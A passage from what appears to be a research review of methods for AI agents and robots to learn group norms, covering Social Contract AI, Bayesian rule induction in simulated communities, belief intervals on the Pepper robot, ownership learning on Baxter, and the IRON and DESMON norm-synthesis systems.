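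Where the group had provided no evidence, the assistant relied on its language model's prior, which differs between models. *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that some language models play close to the selfish benchmark of economic theory, some play more like people, and others offer more than half. Two assistants built on different models could therefore learn the same principle from the same group and still handle its medicine differently.

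The last complication was that some users' tone conflicted with their offers. Some altruistic users were rude, and one offered all 16 dollars while calling the other player an "ungrateful swine". The assistant's offers moved towards theirs, but more slowly, and didn't fully match them within five epochs. Flattery from selfish users had a similar effect. Tone was irrelevant to the policy in these simulations, so attending to it only slowed the assistant down. In a group chat, however, an assistant that ignored tone would miss most rebukes.

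### Whether the users had a norm at all

The simulated users behave alike, but none of them expects anything of the others. By Malle and colleagues' definition, their policy has prevalence without demand, so it is closer to a shared habit than to a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises much of the research on societies of language models for a similar gap. Researchers take convergence in the models' behaviour as evidence of a norm without measuring what the models expect of one another.

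Refusals might have shown a demand, but Fränken and colleagues left the analysis of their refusal data for later. Simulated refusals may not have been informative, though. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) collected 400,000 ultimatum game decisions from 17 open-source models, to which they had assigned personalities with more or less of a "dark factor", roughly a readiness to gain at other people's expense. They report that these personalities changed what the models offered but not how they responded to offers. If GPT-4 behaves the same way, simulated users with a "selfish" instruction may refuse much the same offers as those with an "altruistic" one.

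### Compared with a written constitution

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe how Constitutional AI applies its written principles. A language model answers requests, criticises its answers against the constitution, and revises them. The developers train it on the revised answers, then use further judgements based on the constitution to train a reward model. A change to the constitution therefore affects the model only after further training. Social Contract AI changes only the text of the model's instructions, not the model itself.

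The developers still write the one fixed principle, decide whose games the writer reads, and supply the prior. A written constitution has an advantage in cases like the medicine test, because its authors can decide in advance how the assistant should treat scarce medicine, even if no user has ever had to divide any. In such cases, Social Contract AI falls back on the model's default behavior.

Constitutions have also become much longer. The one Anthropic published in January 2026 has about 22,000 words, arranged in sections and subsections, according to the forum post *Constitutional AI Alignment*, whereas Social Contract AI tries to express a group's norms in a sentence or two. A longer principle would help, but perhaps not enough. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes explicit norms, such as laws, from implicit norms that guide behaviour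 but are hard to put into words, such as how far apart people stand when they talk. An actor that receives only a written principle can't learn an implicit norm from it, although the Social Contract AI paper claims in its subtitle to address such norms.

### What a group does and what it ought to do

If the group is selfish, a successful Social Contract AI will be selfish too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objects more generally that learning from people's existing choices is not enough to make an AI system ethical, because people could be mistaken about what they ought to do. Fränken and colleagues were aware of the problem. In their prompt, they tell the writer that the users' principles "might not necessarily be the most ethically just ones", and then ask it to reproduce them.

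*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) rejects a premise that might be used to close the gap, that machines ought to have the values of the people they serve. Its reason is that most people cheat a little, and a machine that imitated them would do harm. Hiding the bad examples from the machine doesn't justify the premise, because the machine's norms would then come from the principles of whoever decided which examples were bad, as *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out.

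*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection to every method that learns from data about people, including Constitutional AI. A person's choice might express a moral commitment, a whim, conformity, or an attempt to influence the AI, and the paper argues that no amount of behavioural data can show which. This seems too strong, since whims tend not to repeat themselves and a longer record should help to separate them from commitments, though it can't show that a commitment is right.

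One response is to have the assistant learn from what people approve of instead of what they do. In her talk *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that groups hold together through shared judgements about what is and isn't okay. Someone who pads an expense claim may still condemn colleagues who do it, so an assistant that learned from approval and sanctions would be less likely to learn to cheat. But it would still adopt an injustice that the whole group approves of.

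Levine and colleagues, who include Goodman, reply more ambitiously that an AI system should approximate what the affected people would agree to under fair conditions. One way to formalize this is to multiply together each person's gain over what they would have without an agreement, and choose the arrangement with the largest product. Suppose two players divide $10, value money equally, and get nothing if they disagree. A selfish offer of $0 gives a product of 10 × 0 = 0, while an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, the highest possible. An assistant that followed this rule would offer half even in a group where everyone else offers nothing. Fränken and colleagues cite related work on agreement as an inspiration, but their writer only has to match the users' behaviour, so their method doesn't consider what the players would agree to.

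Levine and colleagues also tested whether language models can reason in this way. In their hard cases, an AI agent could benefit everyone only by breaking a common rule, for example by opening a protected file that belongs to a collaborator nobody can reach. Models that simulated a negotiation between the people involved got nearly all the cases right, while models that only applied rules often got the hard ones wrong. But the researchers decided the right answers themselves, so although the experiment shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning, it can't show that the collaborator would have agreed.

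The idea that one ought to do what people would agree to is itself a moral premise, so Levine and colleagues haven't derived values from facts either. They state this premise openly, so others can dispute it. Their approach is close to Gabriel's recommendation to look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements.

Social Contract AI also allows a safeguard that its inventors didn't test. The inferred principle is a short text, so a member of the group could read it and veto "keep as much as you can" before the actor uses it. The reviewer would need to avoid vetoing every principle that lacks a moral justification, because that would also remove "silly rules". According to *Reading the Room* (2026), groups enforce these arbitrary norms, which have no material benefit but help keep the whole system of norms stable.

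### Later work

There is little later work on the method. Fränken and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023 and called their results preliminary. The most similar method is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which also turns behaviour into written principles but starts from a fixed dataset in which people chose between pairs of answers. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests which ones help a language model reproduce the original choices. Social Contract AI has no such test and can evaluate a principle only after the actor has used it. But the people whose choices Inverse Constitutional AI uses needn't belong to any group, and they don't respond to what the algorithm does.

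Other papers pursue the same aim by different means. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) recovers implicit norms from how real people, rather than simulated users, behaved in a simplified encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle. *SCENE* (2026) places a language model in a simulated group chat with a hidden norm, where the other participants react to its mistakes. It tests language models in general rather than Social Contract AI, but it uses such reactions, which the ultimatum-game study did not analyse.

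## Rules held with degrees of belief, in simulated communities and in robots

Social Contract AI acts on one written principle at a time and doesn't record how likely that principle is to be correct. Another approach gives the agent a list of possible rules, with a separate probability for each. The agent can then follow the rules with high probabilities while it gathers evidence about the others.

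Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents of this kind and put them in a small simulated community with orchards and a river. An agent earns one point for eating an apple and loses 0.01 points for each action. Apples grow back faster where other apples grow nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. The river stays clean only if some agent spends time cleaning it. Each agent's territory is a coloured patch of ground, and nothing physically stops a neighbour from taking the apples there. An agent's appearance marks it as a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian".

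### How a norm becomes a rule

A prohibition consists of an action and an effect the action must not have, for example "don't move onto a square if it holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory". An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. One obligation requires anyone who looks like a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is dirty. Each rule is a test of an agent's history that returns 1 if the agent has violated the rule and 0 if it has complied.

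Each rule combines an action with a context, as in Malle and colleagues' D(A, C). But a value of D midway between prohibition and prescription means the group permits the action, while a probability of 0.5 for a rule means the agent doesn't know whether the group has the rule. The rules themselves have no degrees, so the agent represents "frowned upon" and "forbidden" the same way.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated the candidate rules mechanically, by combining conditions such as the direction an agent faces and the share of the river that is dirty. This gave 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Many differ only in a number (clean the river when it is 30%, 35% or 40% dirty), and some are absurd, such as "don't move if you are looking east".

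### Scoring a rule by what others do

To evaluate a rule, the agent asks how probable the behaviour it has just seen would be if the rule were in force. It first plans on behalf of the agent it is watching, which gives each available action a value: the reward that agent could expect, minus a penalty if the action breaks the rule. It assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the more valuable action:

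P(action | rule) ∝ exp(value of the action if the rule holds)

Then it applies Bayes' rule:

new P(rule) ∝ P(action | rule) × old P(rule)

Suppose an agent next to an apple in a neighbour's territory can only take the apple or walk past. Without a rule against it, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the agent walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. In these simulations, breaking a prohibition subtracts 1 from an action's value, so with the rule both actions are worth 0 and the agent walks past half the time.

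The observer starts with a probability of 5% for the rule, as in the experiments, and sees the agent walk past. It multiplies 0.05 by 0.50 to get 0.025, and 0.95 by 0.27 to get 0.256. The new probability is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.256), or about 9%. If the agent had taken the apple, the probability would have fallen to 3.5%. After ten refusals in a row it reaches 96%, just above the 95% at which an agent starts to obey in some of the experiments. (The real calculation covers every possible move and its later consequences.)

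An agent that leaves an apple alone provides evidence for the rule, because the observer knows that every agent wants apples. This knowledge addresses Malle and colleagues' worry that compliance with a prohibition leaves nothing to observe, but an observer in an office would seldom know as much about what people want. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews methods for identifying norms, treats the detection of prohibitions without enforcement as a separate research question.

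### Why the agent updates one rule at a time

An exact learner would need a probability for every possible set of rules, because several rules can be in force together and affect the same action. Sixty-eight candidate rules form 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 300 billion billion, and the learner would have to update the probability of each set after every observation.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid this with a mean-field approximation, which treats the probability of a set of rules as the product of the probabilities of its rules. The agent can then update each rule's probability separately, as if that rule were the only one in force. This takes 68 small calculations, each like the one about the apple.

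The disadvantage is that the approximate learner can't treat rules as rival explanations of the same behaviour. If a cleaner sets to work whenever the river is dirty, the learner may become more confident of the rules with thresholds of 30%, 35% and 40%, and can end up believing all three. An exact learner that had become confident of one would have less reason to believe the others, an effect known as explaining away.

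### The assumption of shared normativity

Each agent assumes that the others may all be following the same norms while pursuing their own interests, an assumption Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call shared normativity. It lets an agent pool evidence from the whole community, so a refusal by the farmer and a refusal by the cleaner count towards the same rule.

Turning this into probabilities requires two more specific assumptions. One is that other agents are planners who comply with norms. The observer needs this assumption to predict behaviour from a rule, and so to calculate P(action | rule). But the assumption causes errors if it is only roughly right. For example, one of the community's norms requires the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, which means running after the cleaner. The farmer often failed to do this because it was hard, and the observer tended to conclude that there was no such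 norm.

The agent also assumes that everyone else acts as if certain of the norms. Otherwise, it would have to estimate what each neighbour believes about each rule, and those beliefs would depend on what the neighbour had seen, including the agent's own actions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that the assumption may be false. It is false whenever the neighbours are newcomers too, and a newcomer who is only trying out a rule looks just like an experienced member who knows it.

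People seem to assume something similar. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) describes an experiment in which 200 Americans judged two scenarios. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and an onlooker may or may not ask the diner to return it. Participants thought a tray-return norm less likely if the diner left the tray, but more likely again if the onlooker then objected. So they combined evidence from two people with different roles, which makes sense for a norm that binds both but not for a private taste. Models that included both norms and desires predicted their judgements better than models with only one.

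The experiment is weaker evidence of learning because many participants were sure of the norm before they had seen anyone act. *NormGym* (2026), a later benchmark, avoids this by using arbitrary norms that a newcomer can't know in advance.

### What the simulated newcomers learned

In the main learning experiment, a single newcomer watched three experienced agents, one in each role, follow five norms for 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeated the simulation 13 times. By the end, the newcomer had usually learned most of the norms, although its belief in the farmer's duty to pay averaged only 0.4.

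They compare these 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error, without a model of the world. The comparison favors the Bayesian newcomer, which starts with a list of possible norms that includes the correct ones, a good model of the world, and knowledge of what the others want.

The newcomer also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end of the episode it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real, or about four out of roughly 13. A quarter of the way through the episode, that share had been higher, at 47%. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, as one would expect from the mean-field approximation. Others described the environment. For example, the newcomer came to believe that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from ever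 getting that dirty.

How much these mistakes matter depends on the rule. A newcomer that cleans the river at both 30% and 40% dirt behaves no differently from one that knows the single correct threshold, but one that stands still when it faces east would be a nuisance. An assistant with a similar record would follow most of its team's norms and a larger number of imaginary ones. Colleagues might not notice, because people seldom complain when an assistant refrains from doing something.

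The norms benefited the community, whose total reward kept rising. Without them, the apple fields soon dried up. The cleaning obligations seem to have contributed most. Prohibitions on picking apples in sparse patches had little effect, probably because the apples saved for later also went uneaten.

### Whether norms outlive the agents who know them

Another experiment gave the agents limited lifespans. The community had six agents, two in each role, and three of the six knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer with the same role replaced it and gave every rule a probability of 5%.

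A prohibition on picking apples too freely survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, though it did the community little good. It applied to everyone, so a newcomer could learn it from all five of the others. The obligations, including the cleaning duty that kept the orchards alive, disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. Most of them applied to only one role, and a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

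The way the agents chose which norms to follow may also have contributed. In this experiment they used posterior sampling, and each agent drew a new set of norms every ten steps. Cleaning the river can take up to 20 steps, so an agent heading there would often draw a set without the cleaning rule on the way and go back to eating apples. Fränken and colleagues advise against redrawing within an episode because of this problem. It is worse in a community, because when an agent abandons its trip to the river, every onlooker also misses evidence that the duty exists.

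### How norms arise when nobody knows any

In the last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomers together with no experienced agent. Each occasionally followed a rule that it thought was unlikely to be a norm. The others mistook it for an agent that knew the norms, so they raised their estimates of the probability that the rule was one and became more likely to follow it. By the end, all three were sure of some of the same norms.

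To check for unanimity, the researchers compared the ordinary average of the agents' beliefs with the geometric mean. If two agents give a rule a probability of 0.95 and the third gives it 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65, but the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is only 0.36. The geometric mean is high only when no agent seriously doubts the rule, and it rose sharply. But the graph covers only the five leading norms among those that had reached 0.95 by the end, so it shows that agents can come to agree on a norm, but not that they agreed about all 68.

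Many of the norms the agents settled on were useless. A ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty arose in eight of the 13 runs, or 61%. (The paper prints "0.61%", but a single run is almost 8% of the total.) A ban on moving while facing east arose in six. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that the built-in penalty for breaking a norm is the cause, since an agent penalized for any violation has a reason to follow a norm whether or not it serves a purpose.

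The agents' assumption that others are certain probably contributes as well. It was false for all of them at the start, and they made it true by acting on it. Similarly, Bicchieri's landlords and the colleagues who send each other congratulatory emoji each mistake the others' conformity for conviction.

The simulated agents never sanction anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out so that they could study how agents learn norms separately from why agents obey them. They point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. A learner that saw rebukes could presumably rule out most of its imaginary norms, such as one against stepping east, because nobody would ever have been rebuked for breaking them.

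### Belief intervals

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the agent has no evidence about a norm, or that it has a lot of conflicting evidence. In the first case the agent should ask someone, but in the second one more answer won't help, because the agent already knows that people disagree.

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, distinguish the two situations using Dempster-Shafer theory, which replaces the single probability with an interval. For the norm "talking is permitted in the library", the lower end of the interval, called belief, is the weight of evidence that supports the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them represents evidence the agent doesn't have yet. The agent therefore starts at [0, 1] and doesn't need a prior.

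When the evidence is yes-or-no answers, each new answer moves both ends of the interval part of the way towards 1 for a yes, or towards 0 for a no. The table shows the result for invented answers, each with an invented weight of 0.1. Split answers alternate, beginning with a yes. The last column gives the probability a Bayesian learner would assign if it started at 0.5 and trusted everyone equally.

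| Answers to "is talking permitted here?" | Interval | Single probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] | 0.5 |
| Ten, all yes | [0.65, 1] | close to 1 |
| Ten, evenly split | [0.31, 0.66] | 0.5 |
| Fifty, evenly split | [0.47, 0.48] | 0.5 |

The width of the interval shows how much evidence there is, and its position shows which way the evidence points. Because the weight is fixed, recent answers count for more than old ones. This helps if the group's norms are changing, but it keeps the estimate from fully settling. One more yes would move the last interval to about [0.52, 0.53].

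A Bayesian learner could make the same distinction if it estimated the share of people who would say yes, rather than the probability that the norm exists. With no evidence, its estimate would be spread over every share from 0 to 100%. After 50 split answers, it would be concentrated near one half. So the problem in the last column comes from using a single number, not from using probabilities.

### What people say about libraries and boardrooms

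*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes more fully the experiment that produced the answers Sarathy and colleagues used. The researchers first showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a cave or a jogging path. Each participant saw four scenes and had a minute per picture to type whatever one may do, may not do, or is supposed to do there. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions mentioned reading, and only 32% mentioned using computers.

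Another 360 people saw the same pictures, each with the seven most frequent answers for that scene and seven actions from other scenes. When asked what is permitted, they accepted 97% of the actions that belonged to the scene and 66% of the others. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. People therefore agree on far more norms than they think to mention. A robot that relied on what people volunteer would learn only a few norms, but it would get clear answers to most of its questions if it asked about particular actions.

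Prohibitions are harder to elicit than prescriptions. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) used a later version of the first task and found that 87.5% of the leading prescriptions belonged to only one of eight scenes, compared with 46% of the leading prohibitions. People also took longer to recognise prohibitions and agreed on them less. *Cognitive properties of norm representations* (2021) reports the same pattern across two studies. In the orchard, by contrast, newcomers picked up prohibitions easily, perhaps because those prohibitions applied to everyone and concerned something everyone wanted.

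### A learner that isn't sure where it is

Sarathy and colleagues gave the answers to two simulated agents that walked from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, while Agent 2 was unsure near the door. For two of the actions, the researchers had answers about only one of the rooms.

Agent 1's results for the library include both kinds of uncertainty. It received no answers about drinking there, so its interval stayed at [0, 1]. For talking, which 42% of people said was allowed, it arrived at [0.27, 0.64]. The midpoints, 0.50 and 0.46, are almost the same, so a single number would hardly have distinguished a question nobody had answered from one on which people disagreed.

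Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining width of the intervals to people's imperfect agreement. Their results don't support this. Everyone allowed reading, yet its interval of [0.63, 1.0] is just as wide as the one for talking, so disagreement shows up in an interval's position rather than its width.

Agent 2 gave talking in the library an interval of [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower than Agent 1's but doesn't include the correct value of 0.42. Near the door, the agent had counted some answers from the boardroom, where everyone agreed that talking was fine, towards the library. These extra answers narrowed the interval but made the estimate less accurate. An interval can show that evidence is scarce, but it can't reveal that some of the evidence came from a different room. An assistant that mistook a managers' thread for an engineers' thread would run the same risk.

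Both agents learned from people's explicit judgements about what is permitted, not from watching their behaviour. They therefore skipped the step that takes up most of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's mathematics, which is inferring what people require from what they do. Sarathy and colleagues still describe their method as learning from observation, on the grounds that a person who is quiet in a library endorses the norm of being quiet there.

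### A robot that asks

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) used belief intervals on a real robot, the humanoid Pepper. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, Pepper looked around and either guessed the type of room or reported the type as unknown, and an experimenter corrected it. Pepper was right in eight of the ten places.

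Pepper then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things like talk loudly or walk around. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three because more would annoy people. Together, the three questions took about ten seconds. Unlike an agent that relies on posterior sampling, Pepper could learn that loud talking is unwelcome in a library without trying it.

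Pepper treated the first answer as final, giving the norm an interval of [1, 1] for a yes and [0, 0] for a no. When the experimenter said that quiet talking was not allowed in one library, the interval was [0, 0]. It widened to [0, 0.5] when the experimenter later said that quiet talking was allowed in the other library.

The published results suggest that this confidence was misplaced. Pepper could ask three questions in each of ten places, or 30 in all. It ended up with intervals for 24 combinations of room type and action, and six of the 24 reflect contradictory answers. If it asked all 30 questions, it asked about the same action in both rooms of the same type exactly six times and got opposite answers every time. Each of its 18 certain norms would then rest on a single answer.

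Ayub and Wagner assume that the human's answers are correct. In their experiment, the answers came from an experimenter who based them on earlier studies, not from the people who used the rooms. Pepper learned what it was allowed to do, but Ayub and Wagner left the use of these norms for later work and didn't test whether the robot would follow them.

### A robot that learns what belongs to whom

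Corrections give a robot more information per sentence than yes-or-no answers, but they are harder to interpret. If someone stops a robot from picking up a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it shouldn't pick the mug up, and that the second follows from the first. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a system that can extract all three.

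The robot's norms are rules such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". The rules are definite, but the robot assigns probabilities to who owns what. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule against throwing the wallet away has a strength of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that strength exceeds a threshold the user has set.

The robot can learn a rule from examples or from a direct instruction. When it learns from examples, it starts with a general ban, such as "forbid throwing away", and adds conditions until the ban no longer covers things people have allowed it to throw away. When somebody states a rule, the robot may narrow it but never widens it, because a person who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it" but hardly ever means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

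A correction can also have two explanations. If a person stops the robot from throwing away a mug that it thinks has a 30% chance of being owned, either the mug has an owner or there is a rule the robot doesn't know. In Tan and colleagues' heuristic, the robot looks for new rules if its current ones conflict with more than 10% of what people have told it. Otherwise it assumes its rules are correct and uses Bayes' rule to revise its estimate of who owns the mug. If the only relevant rule protects owned objects, the probability that the mug is owned rises from 30% to 100%. If the mug is red and the robot already knows a rule against throwing away red things, the probability stays at 30%, because that rule fully explains the correction. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can't reason this way about overlapping rules.

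In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, Tan and colleagues had the system learn three rules. An agent that assumed everything was allowed would have correctly predicted 58% of permissions. The system correctly predicted 99.5% when it knew the owners for certain and had examples for every block, and 76% when it was unsure of the owners and had examples for a quarter of the blocks. In the second case, it often predicted permissions correctly from rules that differed considerably from the real ones. When it was told to throw away everything it was allowed to and was corrected as it went, it made about six mistakes, compared with 15 for the agent that assumed everything was allowed.

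They also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. After a person said "No Baxter, that's mine!" once, the robot finished clearing the table without touching that person's other objects. It inferred which objects were theirs from cues such as position and colour.

### When teachers contradict each other

Suppose one person tells a robot that quiet talking is fine in the library and another says it isn't. A learner that keeps a single probability, starts at 0.5 and trusts both people equally ends up back at 0.5, as if neither had spoken. With the weights used above, a belief interval goes from [0, 1] to [0.09, 0.9], which is still wide enough that the robot should ask more people. If their answers remain evenly split, the interval shrinks towards the middle, and the robot can stop asking and choose the cautious option.

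Pepper's version loses this advantage. A no followed by a yes gave [0, 0.5], and the [0.5, 1] elsewhere in its results presumably came from a yes followed by a no. If so, Pepper leans towards whichever answer it hears first. Pepper also starts out certain, so its interval widens when people disagree, and the width no longer shows how much evidence it has.

An interval represents a contradiction as disagreement about one norm, whereas a rule learner can look for a condition under which both teachers are right. Pepper's contradictory answers came from different libraries, and perhaps one allows quiet talking while the other doesn't. A system like Tan and colleagues' could represent this as two rules if its vocabulary included a term for the building. But with only two answers, any other difference between the libraries, such as carpet colour, would explain the contradiction equally well.

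Tan and colleagues' system also readily accepts people's claims of ownership. If Alexis and Blake both claim an object, it records them as joint owners, whether they share it or one of them is lying. In one demonstration, Baxter refused to throw away an object that belonged to the first user. The second user then claimed to be its only owner and repeated the order, and Baxter threw the object away.

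The robot might do better if it remembered who gave each answer. In Sarathy and colleagues' method, the designer can give some people's answers more weight than others', but the interval doesn't record who gave them. If five librarians say no and five visitors say yes, a robot that weighted them equally would conclude only that opinion is divided, even though the librarians enforce the rules.

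## Internet communities whose rules are learned from complaints and from Wikipedia edits

Pepper learned by asking one person a few questions. An internet community offers far more evidence, because its members constantly complain about posts and undo each other's edits, and a program can read all of these complaints and edits. One group of researchers used simulated complaints to write new norms for a community. Another trained classifiers to recognise what members count as a violation of an existing norm, Wikipedia's ban on vandalism.

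### Writing a norm after each conflict

Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, distinguish two ways to design norms for a group of software agents. Off-line synthesis happens before the agents interact, so the designers need to know in advance which states the system could reach. On-line synthesis happens while the system is running. Their on-line system, IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis machine), is a central authority that watches the agents and publishes norms to them. It doesn't need the agents' help or any knowledge of how they work.

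Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, first tested IRON on a simulated road junction. Each car sees what is to its left, in front of it and to its right, and then either goes or stops. IRON repeats four steps:

1. It looks for a conflict, in this case a collision, that no current norm covers.
2. It picks one of the cars as responsible by comparing the collision with earlier ones. It then looks up what that car saw just beforehand and forbids what the car did. If the car drove into the path of another coming from its left, the new norm is "don't go when a car on your left is heading to your right".
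3. It checks which cars obey the norm, which disobey it, and whether collisions follow.
4. It discards norms that score badly and merges norms that score well.

Each norm has two scores. Effectiveness is the share of cases of obedience that didn't lead to a conflict, and necessity is the share of violations that did. Suppose a norm applies to ten cars at one moment. Six obey and none of them crashes, so effectiveness is 6/6, or 1. Four disobey and one of them crashes, so necessity is 1/4, or 0.25. IRON blends each new result into a running value:

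new value = (1 − γ) × old value + γ × latest result

Both scores start at 0.5. If the learning rate γ is 0.1 (an invented figure), the norm's necessity falls from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475, so a few violations that happen to cause no trouble can't get a good norm discarded. IRON takes the last 100 values of each score and calculates a band from one standard deviation below their average to one above. It discards the norm if the top of either band is below 0.2. It considers merging the norm with others only if the bottom of the band is above 0.6 for effectiveness and above 0.4 for necessity.

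IRON can measure whether a norm is necessary only if some cars break it. The simulated cars do so at random, at a rate the experimenter sets. If they all obeyed, IRON would have no evidence that a norm was unnecessary and would never discard it.

IRON keeps its list of norms short by merging similar ones. If separate norms require cars to stop for an ambulance, a police car and a fire engine, IRON can replace them with one norm about emergency vehicles. It does this only once it has created all the specific norms and they all perform well. It stores the specific norms so it can restore them if the general one proves too broad.

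In one run where cars broke 30% of the norms that applied to them, IRON tried 35 of the 343 possible norms and settled on six, with ten conditions in total. An earlier system called BASE, which combined effectiveness and necessity into a single score, needed 16 norms and 48 conditions. IRON settled on a stable set in all 100 runs when cars broke norms up to 30% of the time and in 78% to 96% of runs when they broke them 40% to 60% of the time, but it failed at 80%.

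One of the six norms required cars to keep their distance from the car in front. Its necessity was only 0.33, because the car in front rarely stopped. Necessity measures how often a violation does harm but not the severity of that harm, so a stricter cut-off would have removed a norm that most human drivers consider important.

### When complaints are the conflicts

In *Applying IRON to a Virtual Community Scenario*, Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues use complaints in place of collisions to detect conflicts in an internet community. A post counts as a conflict if the number of complaints about it, divided by the number of times people have viewed it, is above a threshold. They demonstrated this in one run with ten simulated users, of whom eight mostly behaved well and two mostly posted spam. IRON produced two norms, one prohibiting user 9 from uploading spam and the other prohibiting user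 10 from doing so.

Morales later ran a larger version with 100 simulated users, representing the most active 1% of a community of 10,000. They were either "moderates", who posted only acceptable content and complained about all the spam they saw, or spammers, who posted only spam and never complained about it. With 70 moderates and 30 spammers in a community with three sections, IRON created 90 norms, one for each spammer in each section, and merged them into 30. This took 34 time steps from the first complaints.

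IRON never produced the obvious rule that nobody may post spam. To do so, it needed a norm against spam for each of the 100 users, but it couldn't create one for the moderates because they had never posted spam. Its 30 norms are really individual bans, and unlike norms in the usual sense, they don't apply to newcomers.

Complaints are easier to interpret than collisions in one respect, because the person responsible is whoever uploaded the post. But IRON can no longer measure effectiveness, because a user who decides not to post spam leaves no trace. Malle and colleagues raised the same problem about prohibitions in general. IRON therefore has to rely on necessity alone, now measured as the share of violations that draw complaints.

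Since only moderates complain, a norm against spam has a necessity roughly equal to the share of moderates. The cut-off below which IRON discards a norm therefore works like a quorum. If 70% of users are moderates and the cut-off is 0.5, the norm stays. If only 30% are, IRON discards it, but the next complaint brings it back, and this cycle never ends. IRON was designed for traffic, where it makes sense to react to a single collision, but a single complaint is much weaker evidence that a community wants a rule.

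### Waiting for a majority

In *Automated synthesis of norms in social networks*, Mendizabal Borda (2015) tried to correct this with a system called DESMON. After creating a norm, DESMON first collects more than 50 pieces of evidence about the norm's necessity. It then activates the norm if its average necessity is more than 0.05 above the cut-off, and discards it if the average is more than 0.05 below.

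DESMON also generalises more readily than IRON, using a method from an intermediate system called SIMON. Once it has norms that prohibit two different users from posting spam, it can merge them into a norm for everyone.

Mendizabal Borda ran each system ten times for every combination of community and cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the results were:

| Users who complain about spam | IRON | DESMON |
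|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never settles | No norm |
| 50% | Never settles | Never settles |
| 70% | 30 norms, one per spammer | One norm for everyone |

Mendizabal Borda concludes that DESMON captures the opinion of the majority. This is true at a cut-off of 0.5, but the designer chooses the cut-off. At 0.1, DESMON went against the majority by banning spam in a community where 70% of users were spammers.

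The method also counts silence as approval. This is harmless in the simulation, where everyone who dislikes spam complains every time they see it. But if 70% of members disliked spam and each reported only one spam post in three, about 23% of views would lead to a complaint, and at a cut-off of 0.5 DESMON would classify the norm as unwanted. A spammer could get the same result by registering enough accounts.

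Generalising from a few cases can produce a rule that is too broad. If members complain about adverts from two strangers, DESMON might forbid adverts from everyone, including the club secretary who sells the tickets. IRON generalises more cautiously and would have avoided this mistake.

Mendizabal Borda's project began with a problem at Fanscup, a partner company that runs websites for football fans. Fanscup had made its most active users moderators, but some did nothing and others enforced their own opinions instead of the site's rules, which most users never read. Mendizabal Borda hoped that members would be more willing to follow rules they had helped to make, an idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. The experiments couldn't test this, because the simulated users broke 30% of the norms that applied to them, whether or not they agreed with those norms. A trial with real people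 was planned but had not been run.

### Creating a norm and discovering one

IRON is designed to reduce conflict, not to find out what members already expect of one another. In the traffic results, when cars mostly obeyed, 100 runs at the same junction ended in about 20 different sets of norms. This doesn't matter for preventing collisions, since several sets can do that. But if the cars had already shared a set of norms, at most one of the 20 could have matched it exactly, and the others would have been mistakes.

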